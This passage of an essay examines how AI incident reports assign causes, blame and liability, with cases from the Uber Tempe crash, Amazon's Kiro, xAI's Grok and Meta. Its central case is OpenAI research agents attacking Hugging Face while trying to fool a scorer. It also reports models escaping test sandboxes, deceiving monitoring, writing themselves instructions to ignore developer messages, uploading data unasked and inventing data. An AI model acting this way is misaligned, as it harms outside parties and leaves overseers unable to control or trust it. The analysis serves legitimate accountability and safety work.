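Leveson's method would suit the questions about staff. To answer the question about training, researchers would need access to the research model, perhaps in the secure storage where OpenAI now keeps it. They could retrain from an earlier copy with no message board available and see whether agents still tried to make one. For the questions about Hugging Face, they would need that company's cooperation, because OpenAI can't investigate another company's staff.

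Such an inquiry would take far longer than six days, and OpenAI was right not to wait for it before repairing its systems. OpenAI could publish findings in stages, as long as each report listed the decisions not yet examined.

OpenAI said on 26 August that its separate review was continuing and would inform further improvements to coordination and response. Neither of the documents it published that day gives a date for the review's findings or commits the company to publishing them.

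## How blame and legal liability shape the causes that are stated

Somebody can lose a job, a lawsuit or their liberty because of findings about people's decisions, so report writers have reasons to care which condition they call the cause. In the best-documented example involving an automated system, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018.

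### The Tempe crash and the order of the findings

Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Once the software determined that a collision was imminent, Uber's design prevented emergency braking and left the response to Vasquez. She was looking down until about one second before the car hit Herzberg.

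The Board voted 3–0 on the probable cause, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. The Board found that Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works). The Board attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

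Vasquez's inattention passes the counterfactual test, because the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Some of Uber's decisions may pass it too. The company had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, removed the second employee from each car, and rarely checked its recordings of operators.

Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem". The Board nevertheless named the operator as the probable cause and the company as a contributor. Visual Expert, a website on human perception, calls this surprising because the NTSB accepts that people are bad at monitoring automation.

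The order in which the Board listed the causes can be defended. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that Vasquez knew she must not use a phone while the car was moving, and that she glanced at hers 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Hitchcock and Knobe found that people tend to pick out a broken rule as the cause. But the Board also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so it was less abnormal for someone in her job than for an ordinary driver.

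Prosecutors charged Vasquez and not Uber. The order of the Board's findings can't have influenced the decision about Uber or the company's settlement with Herzberg's family, because both came before the Board voted. In March 2019, eight months before the vote, Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, wrote that she had found no basis for criminal liability for the company. She had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. Uber settled with the family ten days after the crash, according to *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, by Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison.

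A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020, nine months after the Board's vote, so the Board's finding could have influenced the decision to seek charges, though no public evidence establishes that it did. Kratter and Morrison complained that prosecutors had kept the NTSB's critical findings about Uber from the grand jury. They also pointed out that "probable cause" means something different in criminal law, where it is the standard of evidence for an indictment. A judge denied their motion, ABC15 reports. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

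The order in which the NTSB listed the causes didn't determine its recommendations. It made two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle agencies and one to Uber, and none of the six concerned Vasquez. This is a point in favour of the NTSB's format, since a statement of cause can name one person while the recommendations go to organisations.

The order probably did affect how people remember the crash. Five years later, NHPR reported that the Board had found Vasquez's inattention to be "the main cause", although the Board had not used the word "main". The Board's 19 numbered findings were not ranked either. The first was about things that had not contributed, and the second was that the emergency services had responded well. Her lawyers nevertheless treated the numbers as a ranking, and wrote that her conduct "barely cracked NTSB's top ten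 concerns" because it came ninth and tenth.

Her lawyers also disputed the facts behind the verdict. They said she was looking at a company messaging program on a work phone, and that the television show police thought she was watching was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* reports their claim that Uber let operators use the work phone on the road. If they were right, Uber's rules contributed more to the distraction than the probable cause suggests.

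### Amazon and the user

A company that investigates itself has a stake in who looks worse, and it can protect itself by naming a true cause for which someone else is responsible. The NTSB had no such stake when it investigated the crash involving Uber and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

In December 2025, a spending tracker for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, went down in one region. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error", that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the involvement of an AI tool was a coincidence. In its public rebuttal, Amazon blamed a misconfigured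 role, meaning a set of permissions, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action.

Amazon may well be right about the permissions. A narrower role would probably have blocked the deletion, just as a narrower credential would have saved the retailer's records. But the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. According to the employees, Kiro itself chose to delete the environment, which helps to explain why the deletion happened. Amazon's comparison with other tools leaves out this difference, since an ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody has written an instruction to delete it.

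Employees also told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval. Both were decisions about how to run the system, so "user error" is too narrow a description. Amazon added mandatory peer review afterwards.

The user was Amazon's own engineer, so the verdict kept responsibility within the company but moved it away from a product that Amazon sells. A customer deciding whether to buy Kiro would reasonably care whether the tool was bad or somebody had set up a good tool badly.

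Amazon and the newspaper also disagreed about an earlier incident. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon was therefore denying only that the event had affected AWS, though a reader could easily have thought it was denying that the event had happened at all.

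### xAI and the employee

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things, such as a baseball player's salary. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values.

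xAI also said that the change had bypassed its review process, and promised new checks on what employees could modify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

The explanation fits the events. The behaviour started suddenly, concerned one subject and stopped within hours, as one would expect from a changed prompt but not from something the model learned in training. Outsiders can less easily judge whether the change was unauthorised, because xAI gave no name, motive or list of people with access. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and that somebody deleted many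 of Grok's replies.

Even if an employee did break the rules, xAI had left that employee able to do so. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February. A company can fairly blame misplaced trust for one unauthorised change, but after two in three months, weak control over prompts seems the more useful cause to name. The promise of new checks suggests that xAI saw this too, although it put the breach of policy first in its statement.

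### Meta and the contractor

In August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a hacking test. A spokesperson said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the testing company Meta had hired, had given the model internet access (quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison, 2026). The model then exploited a security flaw in an outside service. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reports that Meta was still investigating. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls the statement "very brief and vague".

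Irregular had also built the environments for Anthropic's tests, so Meta's explanation is plausible. But Anthropic later added misalignment as a cause in its own account, and Meta's statement explains only how the model reached a real company, not why it attacked that company.

Meta had a part in the incident despite its contractor's mistake, because it chose the contractor, Irregular, and could have tested the isolation itself before starting. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter that called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. The letter rejects a partner's error as an adequate explanation, without disputing that there was a misconfiguration.

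Readers can check a company's stated cause against what the company changes afterwards. Amazon and xAI both blamed a user or an employee and then tightened their own controls, which suggests that the controls had contributed. This is not proof, since a careful company may add a safeguard that would have made no difference. US federal rules of evidence likewise bar claimants from using later repairs to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise delay them.

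### How a list can avoid blame

A list of contributing factors can protect a company just as well. The retailer could report that its management of credentials was immature, that its instructions to agents lacked clarity, that its approval process lagged behind its use of agents, and that its backup arrangements needed improvement. These statements would all be true, but readers couldn't tell from them that anyone had made a decision.

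Suppose the retailer had instead reported that its head of engineering approved an administrator's credential for the agent because a narrower one would have taken two weeks to build. A reader could then ask whether two weeks was too long to wait, who else knew, and whether the same manager had approved other credentials. For readers to ask such questions, the report needs to describe a decision, give the reasons for it and identify the job of the person who made it, but it can leave out that person's name.

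The NTSB's Tempe findings include both a broad condition and a specific decision. "Inadequate safety culture" may be accurate, but nobody is in charge of a culture the way somebody is in charge of a budget. The NTSB also found that Uber made the remaining operator's job harder by removing the second operator. That finding is much easier for other developers to use, because they can recognise their own reasoning in Uber's. Landsberg explained that the tests had been going well and that Uber had made it simpler to record the car's mistakes, so the company decided it no longer needed an observer.

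In its plan after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says it will specify which teams must join the response to misaligned behaviour and who has the right to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. These responsibilities were probably unclear to staff in June, since the company would otherwise have had little need to promise to specify them.

A company can also remove an item from a list of contributing factors less noticeably than it can change a single root cause, because the shortened list still looks complete. In March 2026 Amazon's retail division called a meeting about a series of outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the briefing note's contributing factors included new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".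 Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that somebody deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from the document. There may have been an innocent reason, such as further checks ruling out AI in some of the outages.

A long list of contributing factors can also affect compensation. In some places, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose a customer of the retailer loses $10,000, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the retailer, 30% to the model's developer and 20% to a database vendor that has gone bankrupt. The customer can recover $8,000. If the court had held the retailer wholly responsible, she could have recovered the full $10,000. Courts decide these shares themselves, but a company that expects a lawsuit still has a reason to publish a report that names many other contributors.

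### Honest error and recklessness

To address the worry that reports without blame let everyone off, people who study safety argue for a "just culture", in which an organisation punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped to popularise the idea in healthcare, recommends consoling people after human error, coaching them out of at-risk behaviour (drifting into a shortcut without seeing the danger), and disciplining them for reckless behaviour (knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk).

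Software companies borrowed the idea for their postmortems. Allspaw, who ran operations at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in 2012 for blameless reviews, in which engineers describe what they did and what they knew without fear of punishment. He reasoned that an engineer who expects to lose her job will leave out the details that explain the mistake, so her colleagues won't learn how to prevent it. In a blameless review she is still accountable, in that she has to give a full account and help with the repair.

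Some cases are easy to classify under the scheme. An Amazon engineer made an honest mistake when he let Kiro use permissions he didn't know he had. If an xAI employee did deliberately bypass a review to insert a political instruction, that employee would have no claim to protection.

Vasquez's culpability is harder to judge. Reason, who developed the Swiss cheese model, recommends a substitution test, which asks whether someone with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. The NTSB called her distraction typical, which suggests that many operators would have stopped watching the road after 73 uneventful trips along the same route, the number Landsberg gives. But operators can become inattentive without a television show playing, and she knew the rule about phones. If her lawyers were right about the work phone, her behaviour looks more like a habit that Uber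 had allowed.

Dekker has pressed the question of who decides whether a mistake was honest or reckless. Prosecutors decided in Tempe, but in most AI companies managers would, and they may have made some of the decisions under review. A just culture therefore works best when someone outside the chain of command decides who loses protection.

It also protects people rather than companies. An engineer should be able to admit a mistake without losing her job, but that doesn't mean her employer should escape paying for the damage. A manager at Uber may have made an honest mistake in removing the second operator. Uber could have kept that manager and still owed Herzberg's family compensation.

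### Keeping findings out of court

A promise not to punish employees doesn't bind a court, so some legislators have added legal protection. US law bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB report in a civil suit for damages arising from something the report mentions. In such a suit against Uber, Herzberg's family could not have used the Board's findings on the company's safety culture and would have had to prove the same points with other evidence.

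Under the NTSB's regulations, the ban covers the Board's own report, which contains its conclusions and probable cause, but not the factual reports that investigators write beforehand. A claimant can use the measurements and records but has to find another expert to explain what they mean. The statute's wording also limits the ban to civil suits for damages, and Vasquez's lawyers attached the final report to their motion in her criminal case.

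The rule should allow the Board to state causes more freely, because its wording doesn't directly decide damages suits. But a manufacturer that is a party to an investigation still has reason to argue for a different probable cause, because anyone can read the report, including customers, regulators and claimants' lawyers looking for leads.

Aviation has another kind of protection, for people who report events that nobody else might notice. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, which removes names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, gave the job to NASA because NASA has no power to punish them. The FAA also agrees not to penalise an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten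 days and meets certain other conditions.

This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The cases it does cover usually have no injured person to compensate, so the public gives up little in return for the information. Similar protection for AI would suit an engineer who notices that an agent could have reached the internet but didn't, though not the Hugging Face attack, which had a victim.

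In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a voluntary, anonymised incident database, modelled on NASA's for aviation and run by the US standards agency NIST. They also want governments to clarify who is liable for what. This could encourage companies to report, because a company that can't estimate its liability has reason to treat every cause it writes down as a legal risk. Anonymity would be harder to achieve than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but only a few companies train the largest models, so a report about an unusual incident might identify its author even with the name removed.

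### What lawyers keep off the page

Companies can arrange the protection of legal privilege for themselves. In the United States, it covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A related rule covers work done in anticipation of a lawsuit, which can include the work of technical experts. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a claimant can still ask for the server logs or question engineers, but may not be able to get the expert's analysis of what went wrong.

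Companies can't always keep their investigation reports out of a lawsuit. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank to hand over a report by the security firm Mandiant, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. A ruling like that gives lawyers a reason to keep the investigation for the lawsuit separate from the one engineers use for repairs, and to worry about what either group writes down.

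*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. It found that lawyers often run the response to a cyberattack and hire the technical investigators themselves, in order to support a claim of privilege. The lawyers often restrict the investigators' contact with the client's staff, limit who can see the findings, and tell the investigators not to recommend improvements in writing. Some ask for no written report at all.

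If investigators write nothing, the company has neither a root cause nor a list of contributing factors. If they describe the attacker's route but leave out recommendations, the account will probably focus more on what the attacker did than on what the company failed to do, since a recommendation to add a control implies that the control was missing. The engineers who have to make the repairs may then know less about the breach than the lawyers.

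Interviews are good evidence that these practices exist and of why lawyers adopt them, but they can't establish how often lawyers remove a particular cause, or whether companies that restrict their reports suffer more breaches later. The study was also about attacks by outsiders, whereas in an AI incident the developer's own model may have caused the damage. The developer could therefore face more claims and have more reason for caution. But AI developers have published much longer accounts of some incidents than most companies publish after a data breach.

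OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check the key findings in its report on the Hugging Face attack and to help identify improvements. Companies commonly hire such experts through their lawyers. If OpenAI did so, that would not be evidence that anyone had removed a cause from the published report. To learn whether legal caution affected the report, a reader would need to compare it with what the investigators first wrote.

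### What would settle the question

Supporters of legal protection predict that people will state causes more fully if nobody can use their statements against them. This is plausible, but protected and unprotected reports usually differ in other ways too. The NTSB, for example, has expert staff and legal powers as well as a ban on the use of its reports in damages suits, so the quality of its reports doesn't show how much the ban contributes.

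A change in the law would provide a better comparison. Suppose one state makes the causal analysis in AI incident reports inadmissible in court and a similar state doesn't. In each state, independent investigators with full access to the records would examine a sample of incidents from before and after the law took effect, and researchers would count how many of the causes the investigators found also appeared in the companies' own reports. If the average share rose from four in ten to seven in ten in the state with the new law, and from four in ten to five in ten in the other, the law would have added about two causes in ten. Researchers should count management decisions separately, because companies have the most reason to omit those.

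Researchers would also have to check who could read the reports, because a law might lead companies to write fuller analyses and then keep them confidential. The companies' engineers would learn more, while other developers and the public would learn less. Finally, researchers would need to check whether the additional causes led to repairs, since the hospital studies found that teams often identified several causes and then proposed weak remedies.

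Keeping the causal analysis out of court could leave victims with less money, because their claims would be harder to prove. Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's customers each lost $10,000, and this protection cut their chance of winning from 60% to 40%. Together they would lose $2 million in expected compensation, or $2,000 each. Preventing another incident of the same size would save other customers $10 million, ignoring any compensation they would have received. Protection would therefore break even for customers as a group if the fuller analysis prevented one such incident for every five investigations. But the customers who lost compensation would mostly not be the ones who benefited.

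Society could also lose information if a rule discouraged legal claims. Lawsuits force companies to hand over documents that they would never publish. Trout and colleagues point to the Closed Claims Project, which pooled records of medical malpractice claims and turned them into better practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply. However, lawsuits don't always produce information. Vasquez's lawyers argued that Uber settled so quickly to avoid disclosing documents. They had an interest in saying so, but settling early does let a company avoid disclosure.

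Legislators could reduce the harm to victims by protecting only the analysis, as the NTSB's rules do, and requiring companies to preserve the logs, messages and approvals and give them to claimants. This would still favour people who can afford an expert to interpret the records. A compensation fund that paid without proof of fault would help those who can't, and would give companies less reason to fear a candid report. But it would not produce a public finding of who was responsible, which matters more than the money to some bereaved families.

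## What companies withhold from competitors and what they must report

Companies also have reasons to keep a cause secret when nobody is likely to sue them. A competitor can copy a training method that a report describes, and an attacker can exploit a flaw that it reveals. Most laws on AI incidents allow for this by having companies report to an authority instead of the public, and some don't require the report to state a cause.

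### Causes that are also trade secrets

Several kinds of fact that help to explain AI incidents are also worth money to a competitor:

- Training data and methods can explain why a model behaves badly, but they are also much of what makes one company's model better than another's.
- The scale of a model, and the computing power an agent may spend on a task, reveal a company's costs and plans. OpenAI gave some agents in its hacking tests far larger budgets than its public products allow, so they could keep working on tasks they couldn't solve.
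- A competitor can train its own model on another model's raw reasoning text and gain some of the same ability cheaply. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid this text from users and gave competitive advantage as one reason.
- Prompts show how a company gets good results from its models.
- Details of internal tools help competitors a little and attackers a lot.

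Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's technical report on the attack left out the prompt, any code and the actual messages that agents left one another. Hugging Face's postmortem was shorter but included code and evidence from its systems. Hugging Face risked less by disclosing these details, since most of what it described was the intruder's work.

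The missing prompt matters because it may have contributed to the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, it warned agents that they would fail if they used any weakness other than the intended one, which may have added to the agents' worry about the scorer. An engineer preparing a similar test would want the exact wording. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can use or adapt. If OpenAI used a standard prompt, it could say so without revealing anything confidential. Any change it made to the prompt is a possible contributing factor.

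### The case for withholding

Security is the best argument for withholding details. If a report describes an unrepaired flaw, readers can use it to attack other companies that run the same software. Security researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker first and publish later. Google's Project Zero normally gives the maker 90 days. OpenAI's agents had found unknown flaws in commercial software that other companies also run, so OpenAI had good reason to withhold the details until its supplier could fix them.

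A fault that a model has learned is harder to fix, because retraining takes time and may not work. A report that listed the exact situations that make a model reckless could help someone trigger that behavior. That is a reason to delay publishing the details, but not to hide the recklessness itself, because customers need to know about it before they give the model access to their systems.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private. Some could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended heavy redactions to a METR report on the pace of Anthropic's research by arguing that publishing what speeds up AI research could show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger (reproduced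 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The argument is reasonable for anyone who thinks AI is developing too fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. The argument also applies better to research methods than to most causes of incidents, since knowing that a sandbox had an open connection, for example, doesn't help anyone build a stronger model.

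Companies can often state a cause in general terms and keep the valuable details private. For example, Anthropic left some environments with impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training. Other developers can learn from that decision without seeing the environments, because they can write their own. The retailer could report that its agent's credential was too broad without naming its database vendor. Withholding the cause itself is much harder to defend than withholding the details.

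### What OpenAI could remove from METR's report

Under their agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues could give a general description of the scope and terms of their inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

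Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They marked the paraphrases and the places where they weren't sure what an agent had meant. This is a fair way to handle the limit, but a paraphrase is weaker evidence of why an agent acted than the raw reasoning. A reader who doubts that the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer can't check the reasoning of the 100 agents that the investigators classified.

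OpenAI also removed some figures related to the length of the transcripts, part of an agent's name, and some context about how it had trained and used the research model that led the attack. The name belonged to an agent with a larger budget than its predecessor, so the missing part may have revealed the size of that budget. The missing context about training probably matters most to anyone looking for causes. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents accepted assignments from one another.

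The opening statement is accurate as far as anyone can tell, but it covers only the investigators' conclusions. Training was outside their scope, so redacted information about it could be important to the cause of the attack without affecting those conclusions.

Besides influencing the redactions, OpenAI gave comments that led Wijk and colleagues to make corrections and change some of the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Investigators commonly let a company check a draft for errors. Letting it influence the emphasis is more delicate, because the order of the NTSB's findings on the Tempe crash probably affected how people remember the crash.

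Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free. They also depended on OpenAI for data, staff time and their second and third visits. They admit that knowing their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Few investigators are this open about such pressure, though readers still can't tell which sentences would have been different without it.

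METR had made similar compromises in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It says it contested redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason to, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution. Avoiding comparisons is more harmful, because if two companies ran similar tests and only one had an incident, the differences between the companies are some of the best evidence about its cause. METR concluded that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

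### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's power over METR's publications has varied. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything. Jurkovic and colleagues say it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed when Anthropic reviewed their text. For the November report on the pace of research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

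Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, though it had a veto, but removed a great deal from the November report, where METR had more rights. The subject matter probably explains this better than the terms of the reviews do. The October review assessed a document that Anthropic had written, while the November report drew on internal data about unreleased models. A company's restraint in one inquiry is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another, particularly one about training.

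Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Later that week, on 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms for the outside evaluator METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question these without revealing what was redacted. Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged material remain off limits.

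These terms don't apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. The company plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. Readers should therefore check the terms before they rely much on the word "independent".

For METR's inquiry into the four intrusions by Claude models, Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the incident period and to let employees share confidential information. OpenAI gave investigators narrower access. It set the dates, and the investigators questioned nine researchers. Anthropic has also published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 intrusion so that other researchers can test Anthropic's explanation. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, though it would have had to prepare over a thousand transcripts, and some of its agents wrote about other companies' systems.

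### Access like the NTSB's

Critics of the OpenAI inquiry argue that it wasn't independent, because the company chose the dates, could edit the report and could decline to invite the investigators again. Some want investigators to have the same access as the NTSB and to control the text of their own reports. If companies won't agree, they want a law that requires this after severe incidents.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate without a company's permission. It can inspect equipment and records and issue subpoenas, and its staff write the analysis. Federal law protects trade secrets, and a company can ask the Board to redact them, but the Board can decide to publish one to protect health and safety after notifying the company and hearing its objections.

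Rules for disclosing an AI model's raw reasoning text could follow the U.S. law on cockpit recordings. To protect pilots' privacy, the National Transportation Safety Board may not release the recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could keep most of a model's reasoning private, and investigators would publish the passages they needed to support their findings.

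The comparison with aviation is limited because a short description of a training method could save another AI developer months of work, whereas a competitor can't build an aircraft from a few paragraphs in an accident report. Investigators would need very secure storage, and legislators would have to restrict where investigators could work after leaving the job. Few people outside the companies can analyse a frontier model, so an agency would probably have to hire from the companies it investigates.

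Anthropic's access terms are better than OpenAI's were, but they also depend on the company's consent. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. NDTV reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out these reviews. A company that expects an embarrassing finding could choose a less demanding reviewer or offer the lowest level of access.

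### What the rules require on causes

Four sets of rules in Europe and the United States cover serious incidents involving advanced or high-risk AI:

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | Required information on causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | The chain of events in the first report; a root cause analysis by the final report |
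| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or disruption of critical infrastructure | A causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one; an investigation afterwards, but no stated root cause |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
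| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None |

The Code of Practice has the most demanding requirements on causes, but it binds only the companies that sign it. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "relevant information" about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Code specifies what that information includes. It requires a "root cause analysis" that describes the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure of safeguards. A signatory could therefore comply by listing contributing factors without naming one root cause. The required information also includes patterns that the company noticed in its monitoring, including near misses, which would cover warnings like those OpenAI had in May and June.

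Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The causal link it mentions is between the AI system and the harm, and doesn't cover why the system went wrong. The European Commission also asks for root causes in the final report, through its reporting form. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, so Article 73 should have little practical effect before those dates.

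California has required incident reports since 1 January 2026, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. California also asks whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could satisfy California's law, SB 53, by reporting that an agent had deceived its monitoring system on a certain day, without explaining why. Leaving out the causes makes sense in a first notice, which has to be quick, but neither state requires a later report that includes them.

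The thresholds also exclude a lot. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack caused no deaths or injuries, and no damage on that scale. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents tried to fool a scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI could therefore argue that it did not have to report the largest known attack by AI agents to California.

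The EU Code fits the attack better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. But a company could dispute whether the Code covers a research model that it never released in Europe.

None of these rules requires the company to publish its account of the causes. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, once a year from 2027. Engineers at other companies will learn from an incident report only if the authority shares its lessons, and the authority will have little to share if the report doesn't give causes.

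### What companies publish voluntarily

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting them. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case, which safety and alignment teams then put on one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which usually involve other organisations, will take longer. The company can issue a first notice before an investigation ends, but it can delay details for security or legal reasons. Employees whose managers overrule them can appeal to senior leaders.

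The deadlines are tight for simple cases and loosest for incidents that affect other organisations, where an early warning may be most useful to the people harmed. One reason is that OpenAI may need to let a victim repair a flaw before publishing. But OpenAI could tell the victim privately at once and give the public a date by which it will publish a full account.

Disclosure can also take a long time when there is no deadline. The earliest of the six incidents took place the previous October, and OpenAI disclosed it about 11 months later. Then, and again in January, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user. If other developers had heard about this in the autumn, they might have checked their own agents for the same behaviour.

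A report can be late because the company was slow to detect the incident or slow to publish it. Anthropic disclosed the January 2026 intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6 about eight months after it happened. Its staff had found the intrusion only in August, so a rule requiring publication within 12 business days of discovery would have shortened the delay by a few weeks at most. To find it sooner, Anthropic would have needed better searches of its transcripts.

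OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the six incidents happened because it had lacked security controls that would have caught the behaviour, and because its models had improved faster than it expected. These general reasons may both be true, but they don't explain why one model invented earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures, or why another wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from the developer. Those behaviours may have separate causes in training. The general reasons are useful to a manager setting a security budget, but they don't help someone who trains models much.

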